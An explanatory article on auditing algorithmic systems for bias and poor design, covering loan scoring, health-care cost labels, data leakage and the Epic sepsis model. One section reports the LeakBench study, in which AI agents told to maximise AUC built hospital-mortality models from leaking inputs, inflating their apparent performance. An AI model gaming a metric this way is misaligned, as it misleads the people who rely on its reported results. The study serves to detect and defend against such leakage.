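# Auditing an AI system for bias and poor design, and for whether it explains its recommendations and states its confidence

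## What such an audit asks and what it works with

An algorithm audit is an examination of an automated system against some standard, usually by people who did not build it. These systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or extra medical care. Some give each person a score, while others are language models that generate written advice on each case. The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, found people using it for newspaper investigations done without any access to the system, companies' own checks before launch, and formal reviews by independent firms.

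In *Why We Need to Audit Algorithms* (Harvard Business Review, November 2018), James Guszcza, Iyad Rahwan, Will Bible, Manuel Cebrian and Vic Katyal argued for a profession of algorithm auditors. Three of them worked for Deloitte, which sells audits, and two at the MIT Media Lab. They took financial auditing as their model. Companies publish financial statements and pay independent auditors to check them because outsiders cannot see into a company and managers could exploit that. An algorithm that affects many people is just as opaque to those people, so the five thought it should face comparable scrutiny.

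They proposed a long list of questions about an AI system. Does the data represent reality, and is today's reality the right one to learn from? Is the system transparent enough to its users? Will people use it in a socially acceptable way, or for deception? Might it do psychological harm or exploit human weaknesses? Is there evidence of "internal bias or incompetence in its design"? Does it adequately report how it reaches its recommendations, and how confident it is? The last two questions cover bias, competence, reasons and confidence, and an auditor can check all four by testing the system itself with statistics and experiments. The answers to questions about purpose and use depend much more on the people who deploy it.

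### What the comparison with accounting promises

Under *AS 1000* (PCAOB, 2024), the general standard from the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, a financial auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. This is a high level of assurance, but not an absolute one. The auditor must be independent of the company, both in fact and in appearance. The auditor's opinion states whether the accounts present the company fairly under the applicable reporting rules. Without such rules, an auditor "would have no uniform standard for judging" the accounts, according to an earlier standard quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2023).

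Guszcza and colleagues wanted the same restraint from algorithm auditors. In their view, society sets the conventions through its legislators and regulators, and the auditor has the more routine job of checking that a system conforms to them. Their example was a dispute over a US tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists and the tool's maker reached opposite conclusions because they used different definitions of fairness, so no auditor could resolve the dispute by measuring more carefully.

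Algorithm auditing mostly lacks the conventions that accounting has. Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how to perform such audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) reports that even the phrase "reasonable assurance" has no firm definition, and that Google objected to it because auditors in such a new field would apply it inconsistently.

Settled conventions can also change. US regulators have long looked for discrimination in lending using disparate impact, a statistical test for practices that harm one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule to stop using the test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Two civic groups sued over the change on 29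 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. If an auditor found in both March and December that a loan model refused one group twice as often as another, whether that gap counted as a failure under the Act would depend on the date, and perhaps on how a federal court in Massachusetts rules.

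So it seems wise for auditors to report the measurement separately from the verdict. Lam and colleagues partly separate the two in what they call a criterion audit, where the auditor judges the system against public criteria, each specific enough for the evidence to show whether the system meets it.

### One loan system and four separate faults

Suppose a lender runs software that gives each applicant a risk score and recommends refusal when the score is high.

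The software could have either fault, bias or poor design, without the other. It would be biased if its mistakes fell mostly on people from one part of town, even if its developers had cleaned the data carefully, tested the model on new applicants and found it accurate. It would be poorly designed, without favouring anyone, if the training data included a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has fallen behind. The model would then do very well in testing but be close to useless on new applicants, for whom that field is always blank. This design fault is called leakage, which means using information in training or testing that nobody would have when making the real prediction.

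Or the predictions might be good and even-handed, but come from several hundred inputs that the model combines in ways nobody at the lender can trace, so a refused applicant gets a number and no reason. A system that gives true reasons can still be overconfident. For example, it might correctly report that heavy existing debt drove an applicant's score, but put the chance of default at 90% when 60% of similar applicants default.

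An auditor can infer very little from a clean result on one of these checks about how a system will do on the others. Banks already do some of this work, though they mainly check competence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as examining a model's design and data, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and watching how it performs in use. The guidance is not binding. It also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so reviewers could leave out a bias that cost the bank nothing unless the bank separately checked its compliance with discrimination law.

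### From past cases to a recommendation

The lender's developers first choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. It might be whether a borrower missed three payments in a row within two years. Each past loan gets a 1 if that happened and a 0 if it did not. Then they choose the inputs, such as income, existing debts and years at the same address. In training, a computer searches for a formula that turns the inputs into a good guess at the label across all the past loans.

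The ideal formula has a simple description. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, write it as

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where X stands for the inputs and Y for the label. In words: among all people with exactly these inputs, what share default? No lender has enough past borrowers to look up the answer for every combination of inputs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The trained model approximates it, and the approximation is the score.

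To turn a score into a recommendation, the lender needs a threshold above which the system flags an application for refusal. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the lender loses $1,000 in profit by refusing someone who would have repaid, and $4,000 by lending to someone who defaults. For an applicant with default probability p, lending costs $4,000p on average and refusing costs $1,000(1 − p). Refusal is cheaper once p passes 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 0.5. This calculation omits the applicant's own loss from a wrong refusal unless someone adds it, so the threshold is a policy choice that an auditor should ask about.

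Now the lender tests the finished model on 1,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. It granted these loans before it had the model and kept them out of the training data.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for refusal | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the outcome, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the system flags, here 90 out of 900, also 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, here 60 out of 150, or 40%.

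The last two are easy to confuse, and people often confuse them in public arguments about such systems. The same 90 people are 10% of the good borrowers and 60% of the flagged borrowers. A vendor and a critic can therefore both be telling the truth when the vendor advertises that the system wrongly flags only one good borrower in ten and the critic answers that most of the people it flags are good borrowers.

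Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either. The model is right in 870 of 1,000 cases, or 87%, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right in 900. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts no fatal traffic accident, which is nearly always correct but useless for assessing risk.

Precision also moves with the base rate, even when the model itself stays the same. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of defaulters that the model catches (60% here) and f for the false positive rate. Then

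precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

With b at 10% this gives 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. Move the model to a region where only 5% of borrowers default, keep s and f as they were, and precision drops to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. Three flags in four are now wrong. (The same arithmetic is behind much of the conflict between measures of fairness, since groups of applicants often differ in their base rates.)

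Sampling error also makes estimates from small groups unreliable. With 150 flagged cases, the usual 95% margin around a precision of 40% is about 8 percentage points either way. For a minority group with 15 flagged cases, it is about 25 points, so the estimate can hardly support a finding. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe in *Access Denied* that audits have commonly reported group measures as single values, without intervals.

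Another limit is that the table includes only people who got a loan. Applicants the lender turned away in those years have no recorded outcome, so the table doesn't show how the model would have judged them.

### When the system answers in words

The bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, saying it is new and changing fast. Several parts of the scheme above do not fit generative AI well.

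A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. Developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Neither stage requires anyone to supply a label for "defaulted". If the lender replaced its scoring software with a language model that reads the application and writes a paragraph of advice, an auditor could examine only that paragraph, because there would be no risk score or threshold.

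An auditor can still build the table, but has to construct the missing parts. This involves keeping the model version and the lender's standing instructions to it constant, running all 1,000 applications, and sorting the replies into "refuse", "lend" and neither. Replies that decline to judge or pass the case to a person are abstentions, which expand the table from four cells to six. These systems usually pick their words partly at random, so the same application can draw different advice on different runs. Running each application ten times helps show how much the advice varies. If seven of the ten replies recommend refusal, the 70% measures how consistent the model's advice is, not the chance of default.

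Reasons and confidence differ even more between scoring models and language models. A scoring model gives reasons only if someone adds a tool to extract them, while a language model gives fluent reasons whenever asked. Those reasons are also generated text, and they can sound plausible without being faithful, meaning that they don't identify what actually drove the advice. A language model's confidence can appear as a percentage in the reply, as a word like "probably", or in the probabilities it assigns to each word as it writes, and these may not agree.

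The object of the audit is also less clear. The lender in this example would probably rent its model from another company. A firm that rents a model typically has the logs, prompts and standing instructions, but not the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its training data, as described in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The same model also helps teachers plan lessons and programmers write software. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) warn in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that an average over all those uses can hide bad behaviour in one of them. A favourable general report on the model is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves in lending.

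### Levels of access

The checks an auditor can carry out depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor submits inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access to the model's inner workings, with degrees of grey-box access in between. They add "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and the developer's own test results. The table below gives data on real cases its own row because nobody can fill in the four cells without recorded outcomes.

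| Level of access | What the auditor can use | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies or scores for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Paired tests (two inputs that differ in one detail); whether the system gives reasons and a confidence figure at all |
| The data | Records of real cases with score, outcome and group | Base rate, false positive rate and precision, overall and by group; whether stated confidence matches results |
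| The model itself | Weights and inner calculations; for a language model, also word probabilities | Stronger tests of whether stated reasons are faithful |
| Code and development records | Source code, training data, design documents, internal tests | Choice of label, leakage, quality of the developer's testing |

One level of access does not necessarily include the others. An auditor who has the complete development archive but cannot query the system cannot run a single test case. Access can also be partial within a level. As Zaccour and colleagues set out, an auditor given data may receive individual records with the model's outputs, individual records without them, or only summary totals. An auditor given access to the model may have what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

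More access helps some checks more than others. In simulated audits reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), extra queries improved estimates of a gap between groups more than access to the model's internals did. But an auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance at detecting a developer who had swapped in the answer to a different query.

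Companies that use a model can face the same limits as outsiders. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that a bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology from the vendor, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and check its results.

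## Whether the system predicts the right thing from the right data

A bank that cannot see its vendor's code can still ask what the model predicts, though people who use such a system every day may not know. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) based *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* on their work with dozens of health-care organisations. The guide gives an example in which an auditor asks a health system's staff what their model predicts. The team lead, a bit confused, answers "risk". Only the vendor's promotional material reveals that the model predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year.

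This design review comes before any statistics. The auditor writes down the decision that the system informs, the outcome that matters for that decision, the label, and any reason why the label might misrepresent that outcome for some groups. These rows are adapted from the *Playbook*:

| Decision | Outcome that matters | Label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients get extra care | Health needs that extra help could ease | Total cost of care | Health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs |
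| Which emergency patients to assess first | A condition needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating, plus the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases |
| How to schedule clinic visits | Patients choosing not to come | Any missed visit | Some groups face more barriers to getting there |
| How to grade arthritis of the knee | Severity of the disease | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

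The auditor then asks who is missing from the data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child maltreatment learned partly from public assistance records, so it has little information on families who pay for private care. A large dataset doesn't necessarily solve this. The paper also describes a pre-trial risk tool built on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

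The auditor also needs to know who produced each label and how. A diagnosis code in an insurance claim, for instance, depends partly on the doctor's skill and the hospital's billing habits. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell (2023) tells auditors to look for documents on where the data came from, how the developer labelled it and which assumptions the model rests on.

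### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

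The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later medical records, which is far more than outsiders usually get. They reasoned that if the score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick on average:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where R is the score and H is a measure of health in the following year, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern. This is useful corroboration, because a count of diagnoses partly reflects who gets to see a doctor.

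To express the gap in terms of places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had made its prediction.

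The cause was the label, cost, which the software predicted about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how sick they were. An auditor who checked the software only against that label would have passed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) makes this point about conventional validity checks in general, and argues that ethical review should start before anyone trains a model.

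The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
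| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The group then accounted for less of the total spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to cut costs would give up some potential savings.

The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

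*Unabashed Bias* (Omar, 2021) reports that two New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the maker's parent company, on the day the study came out. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that health systems and doctors could address any gaps. But Omar quotes a brochure that promoted the product as a way to find people in need of "specialized intervention programs". The company was defending cost as the label, although its customers were using the score for a different decision. The review's written record of the decision and the label should reveal such a mismatch before anyone buys the software.

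Other developers and researchers have since adopted the test. Milliman (2020), which sells a competing risk model, tested its model for racial bias with similar measures. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that identified the least biased label in the cost data using only 1,024 patients. The check would then need much less data, but the method compares only labels already in the data, so someone still has to think of measuring illness.

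### Labels that copy people, and people without labels

When no objective outcome exists, developers often train systems on past human decisions. Omar describes how St George's Hospital in the UK used its earlier admissions decisions to build a program for sorting medical school applicants. The program disfavoured women and ethnic minorities with equal credentials, as the earlier decisions had.

Testing such a model on more past decisions doesn't help, because copying the bias improves its test results. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth, then made biased copies that raised men's scores and lowered women's. Models given the full text of the applications predicted the biased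 scores best. A model limited to 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant predicted the biased scores less accurately but the original scores more accurately.

So the auditor needs something other than the label to compare with. One test is to take the human scores and ask whether men and women with the same relevant qualifications received the same score. In the original admissions data, men scored 0.17 points higher after this adjustment, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.41, so there was no clear sign of bias. The result is only as good as the list of qualifications. (Amsterdam's welfare model, which a later section follows, also had subjective labels.)

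A model can be biased even if its labels are fair. Amazon once built a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and most people blamed past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that this can also happen with fair labels, if the model's inputs omit something relevant to the job that is correlated with gender.

The lender's test table left out everyone it had turned away, and real systems have the same gap. Upstart, a US lending company, knows about defaults only among people who got loans, and HireVue trains its hiring models on people the employer has already hired, as Wang and colleagues note. The auditor can first calculate the share of applicants in each group who have a recorded outcome, and then work out how much the missing outcomes could change the results. The lender had 100 defaults in 1,000 loans. If it had turned away another 500 applicants, the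 default rate among all 1,500 could be anywhere from 6.7%, if all 500 would have repaid, to 40%, if none would have.

Only assumptions or new data can narrow that range. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, although it would lose money on some of them. Without such a sample, the lender never learns which refusals were wrong, because refused applicants have no chance to show that they would have repaid.

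Treatment can distort outcomes in a similar way. Omar describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them sooner and more intensively. An auditor should therefore ask what was already being done for the people in the data. (Leakage is a separate fault, which the next section covers.)

### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

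Developers often respond to worries about bias by deleting race or gender from the inputs. To test whether this has worked, the auditor trains a second model to predict the deleted trait from the remaining inputs, then tests it on people who were not in its training data. The usual measure is AUC. For gender, this is the chance that the second model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, which would be 50% if the model were guessing.

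Isley and colleagues left gender out of their inputs, but the second model still predicted it with an AUC of 99.6% because the application documents were full of names and pronouns. They then rewrote the documents to hide names, pronouns, titles and other obvious cues, and the AUC fell only to 81.3%. It was 61.7% when they used the 396 criteria instead of the full text.

A high figure shows that the inputs could reveal the trait. How much harm this does depends on the label, as Isley and colleagues show with a formula. If the label gives men an advantage of b points and women an equal disadvantage, then

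added bias = 2b × d,

where d is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male changes when the same application is rewritten from female to male. The formula assumes that the bias in the label depends only on gender. In their data d was 0.91, so with b at 1 the model passed on about 1.8 of the 2 points. With b at 2.5, the top fifth of applicants included almost no women. If the label is fair, b is zero and this route to bias closes, however easily the inputs give gender away.

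This is why deleting race did not reduce the bias in the health-care algorithm. The *Playbook* suggests that a model with the right label may do better with race included. Deleting race can also hinder an audit, because auditors can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Where records are missing, the *Playbook* recommends estimating race from surnames and addresses, a method that works better for groups than for individuals.

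A developer could go further and remove every trace of the trait. Isley and colleagues show that if this fully succeeded, the model would select men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants, even if one group were better qualified.

### Whether to predict at all

Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Wang and colleagues think the default answer should be no for one large class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and a decision about that person is made based on the prediction.

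"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to using predictions about people to make decisions about them. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision; the label differs from the real goal; the training data doesn't match the people the system is used on; social outcomes are hard to predict; gaps between groups persist; proper appeals cost more than automation saves; and people learn to game the score. The first is perhaps the least familiar. A model may correctly predict which students will leave college without identifying which of them extra tutoring would help. Tutoring would be wasted on a student who is leaving to move to another city.

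Each objection has possible remedies, such as experiments to measure whether an intervention works, or staff to hear appeals. Wang and colleagues argue that these remedies eliminate the speed and savings that made the system attractive. They conclude that developers should have to justify these systems before using them, instead of critics having to prove harm each time.

Wang and colleagues checked eight systems in use against all seven objections, but their evidence is uneven. Researchers have extensively studied COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending. For Velogica, a life insurance model, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research.

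People may still make worse decisions than the system. When the health-care study came out, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani said in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2019) that he and colleagues had found machine-learning systems to be biased, but less so than people. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Low-Value Health Care*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with a model's predictions, and reported both wasted tests and missed heart attacks.

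The health-care study also supports the reply. Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had picked the patients in each score band whom the illness model rated sickest, the figure would have been 26.9%. However, Wang and colleagues cite research in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did.

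The reply doesn't justify any particular system until someone compares that system with the decisions it replaces, on the same cases and against the same outcome. Wang and colleagues also suggest alternatives to both human judgment and machine learning, such as simple published rules or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Their case for putting the burden of proof on developers seems strong, especially where a wrong decision means someone loses their liberty or their child. Their case for presuming all such systems illegitimate is weaker, because it depends on how bad the alternatives are, which varies by use.

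### Unmeasured outcomes and missing records

The design review often stalls because no dataset directly measures the outcome that matters, such as health need or creditworthiness. The *Playbook* recommends using several imperfect measures and checking whether they agree. For emergency triage, it asked experienced doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses and test results available in the records. By that standard, the existing triage system caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. All of these measures leave out patients who never came to hospital.

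The other common obstacle is that nobody wrote down why the developers chose a label or left out certain people. Galdon Clavell's checklist calls for a justification for any missing document, but one written for the auditor may not give the developers' original reason. Even without knowing that reason, an auditor with the data can still train models on other plausible labels and report how much the choice changes who gets help, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for a system whose developers had chosen cost.

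## Whether the system was competently built and works on new cases

Suppose the lender has chosen a label that fits its decision, and its developers report an AUC of 85%, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor needs to find out whether others can reproduce this figure and whether the model would do as well on next month's applicants.

### Rebuilding the result and checking the split

The auditor starts by running the developers' code on the developers' data. This sounds trivial but often fails, because someone has since updated the data, or because nobody saved the random seed that decided which cases went into the test. (Amsterdam could not reproduce the split behind its own welfare model, as a later section describes.)

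Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, show one way to prevent this. For each original file, their public collection of 19 loan-default datasets stores a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If a rebuilt dataset doesn't match the stored record, the software stops with an error. A match only shows that the developers reported what their code does, and the code may still contain a mistake.

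Many of these mistakes are in the split between training and test cases. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), the right split depends on what will be new when the system is in use. If the lender will mostly score new customers, all of one borrower's loans belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model can do well by recognising borrowers it has already seen. If the lender plans to expand into new regions, the test should hold out whole regions. For a claim about new people, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases. Repeating the wrong split many times gives a stable result, but it still doesn't measure how well the system works on the kind of new cases it will be used for.

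A subtler problem is that a test can train the model on outcomes that nobody would have known yet. The lender's label takes two years to settle, so a model that scores applicants in January 2026 can learn only from loans made before January 2024. A test that trains it on loans up to December 2025 ignores this delay. Liashkov and colleagues found this flaw in a general benchmark, which trains models on loans issued before 2016 and tests them on loans issued in 2016, with no gap.

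The auditor should also ask how often the developers looked at the test results. If they tried forty versions of the model and kept the one with the best test score, that score is probably too high, and they need fresh cases to find out by how much.

### How leakage gets in and how much it adds

Scientists have made these mistakes for decades. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a survey of leakage in research that uses machine learning. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted it into eight types.

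More recent work measures how much each type matters. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compares 600 pairs of runs across eight datasets. Both runs in a pair used the same model and splits, but one included a single mistake. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) compares ways of testing a model that predicts three-year survival from gene activity, using 2,015 samples from 14 ovarian cancer studies. The table describes the mistakes in the lender's terms.

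| Mistake | Example at the lender | Effect on AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning categories into numbers with the help of test outcomes | Replacing each postcode with its default rate, calculated over all loans | +2.4 points | Sharma |
| Choosing inputs before the split | Keeping the 25 inputs that best match the outcomes of all loans | +1.9 points | Sharma |
| Duplicate cases | The same loan appears in both training and testing | +1.5 points | Sharma |
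| Filling gaps before the split | Replacing missing incomes with the median of all applicants | About zero | Sharma |
| Related cases on both sides | Loans from one branch appear in both training and testing | +3.5 points | Korkmaz |
| Inputs recorded after the outcome | A field that staff fill in once a borrower falls behind | 100% with such inputs alone, 76.8% with legitimate ones | Liashkov and colleagues |

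These averages are a rough guide at best. On several of Sharma's datasets, the model built without these mistakes was already nearly perfect, which left little room for inflation. The first mistake also gets much worse when categories are small. It added 5.9 points with about two cases per category, because each test case's own outcome then makes up a large part of the number that replaces its category. Duplicates raised the scores of random forests, which combine many decision trees, about four times as much as those of logistic regression, a standard statistical formula.

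The last row comes from the records of Bondora, a lender operating in Estonia, Finland and Spain. It shows by far the largest effect in the table, from a type of leakage that Sharma's experiment did not cover.

### Automated tests for leakage

Liashkov and colleagues run eight automated tests on their datasets. One flags any numeric input that, by itself, has an AUC above 95% or below 5%, since a legitimate input rarely predicts the outcome that well. Another checks whether a case's position in the file predicts its outcome, as it would if the lender's software exported all the defaulters first. A third looks for identifiers, which are columns with a different value in every row. An account number should not predict risk, but it may if the collections department issues new numbers. Other tests look for fields that are blank mainly when a borrower defaulted, and for inputs that someone has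 already marked as recorded too late.

They also plant a known leak to check that each test catches it, because a test that never finds anything might simply be broken.

Leaks can still get through. The Bondora records contained 31 columns of information that the lender could not have known when it made the decision. The single-input test caught one of them. The other 30 passed individually but together predicted every outcome perfectly. In a set of US small-business loans, the leak was in the length of the loan in months. Loans that ran to their full term had lengths in whole years, while loans that failed could stop in any month. Of the loans with a length divisible by 12, 3.6% had defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest.

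Korkmaz tested this weakness by adding a noisy copy of the outcome to the cancer data. The copy had an AUC of about 77% on its own, well below the level that triggers a warning. A second test, which uses all the inputs together, reacted to the leaky data. But in simulations where the legitimate inputs were good predictors, that test also reacted to every clean dataset, so it can't distinguish a leak from legitimate inputs that predict well.

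A clean scan is therefore weak evidence against leakage. The auditor can check more reliably, though more slowly, by asking the people who do the work who records each input, when they record it, and whether anyone changes it later.

### When AI agents build the model

Developers increasingly leave the choice of inputs to AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents avoid leakage when they build a model to predict which patients will die in hospital. The main experiment used simulated admissions with a death rate of about 8%. The data included the length of the stay, the procedures performed, and later complications, none of which are known when a patient arrives.

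When the instructions said only to maximise AUC, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash used leaking inputs in ten out of ten runs. When the instructions said to predict at the time of admission, neither model did so in any of ten runs. In August 2026, two older models were run under the same time-of-admission instruction. DeepSeek V3 used leaking inputs in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four, although Bao and colleagues lack full logs of those runs. A single test of Claude Fable 5.1 produced no leakage under either instruction.

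The agents may not have been trying to cheat. A simple program that repeatedly adds the input that most improves the score also picked every leaking input in all ten runs. The instruction to maximise AUC rewards leakage, and people under pressure to report a good score have the same incentive.

AUC also made the damage look small. Removing the leaking inputs lowered AUC by only about 6 points, but precision averaged over all thresholds fell from 0.45 to 0.27 for a typical leaky model, where guessing would score about 0.08. When an outcome is rare, an auditor who looks only at AUC could dismiss a leak that accounts for much of the model's apparent precision.

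Bao and colleagues compared two automated defences. A filter that searched for suspicious names, such as "length of stay", caught the leak in all ten runs, but missed it every time after they renamed the column "severity index". The other defence traced each input back to its original fields and looked up when those fields become available. It caught the leak every time. It rejects any input without a declared origin, but it would accept a false declaration. Clinicians have also not yet confirmed the researchers' judgement of which fields in the real hospital data arrive too late.

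### Comparing with something simple

Next the auditor runs a much simpler method on the same test cases. For the lender, this could be logistic regression on five obvious inputs, or its existing credit rules. If the simple method does as well, the complex model's extra complexity only makes the system more expensive and harder to understand.

Complex models often do no better than simple ones in this comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers in which machine learning seemed to predict civil wars far better than older statistical models, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage. In LeakBench, plain logistic regression with legitimate inputs scored 0.33 on the precision measure, compared with 0.27 for the leaky model after it was repaired.

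A baseline can also be what people already do. A hospital, for example, gains little from a warning about a patient its doctors are already treating. The best-known external validation of a medical prediction model included this comparison.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US hospitals, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83% in its information sheet.

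*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only 843 of those alerts were correct, a precision of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The benefit over what doctors were already doing was smaller still, because the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

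In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons why the two sets of figures differed so much. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed any score that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic had measured something that was not useful to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

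A second Michigan team looked at the timing more closely, using the records of 77,000 patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect a serious infection, so the model's scores seem to have reflected their suspicions. A check of timestamps would not necessarily catch this, because the order was already in the record when the model produced its score, so the auditor also has to ask whether the information arrives early enough to help anyone.

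Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 65%, but chance would explain very little of the variation between sites. The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

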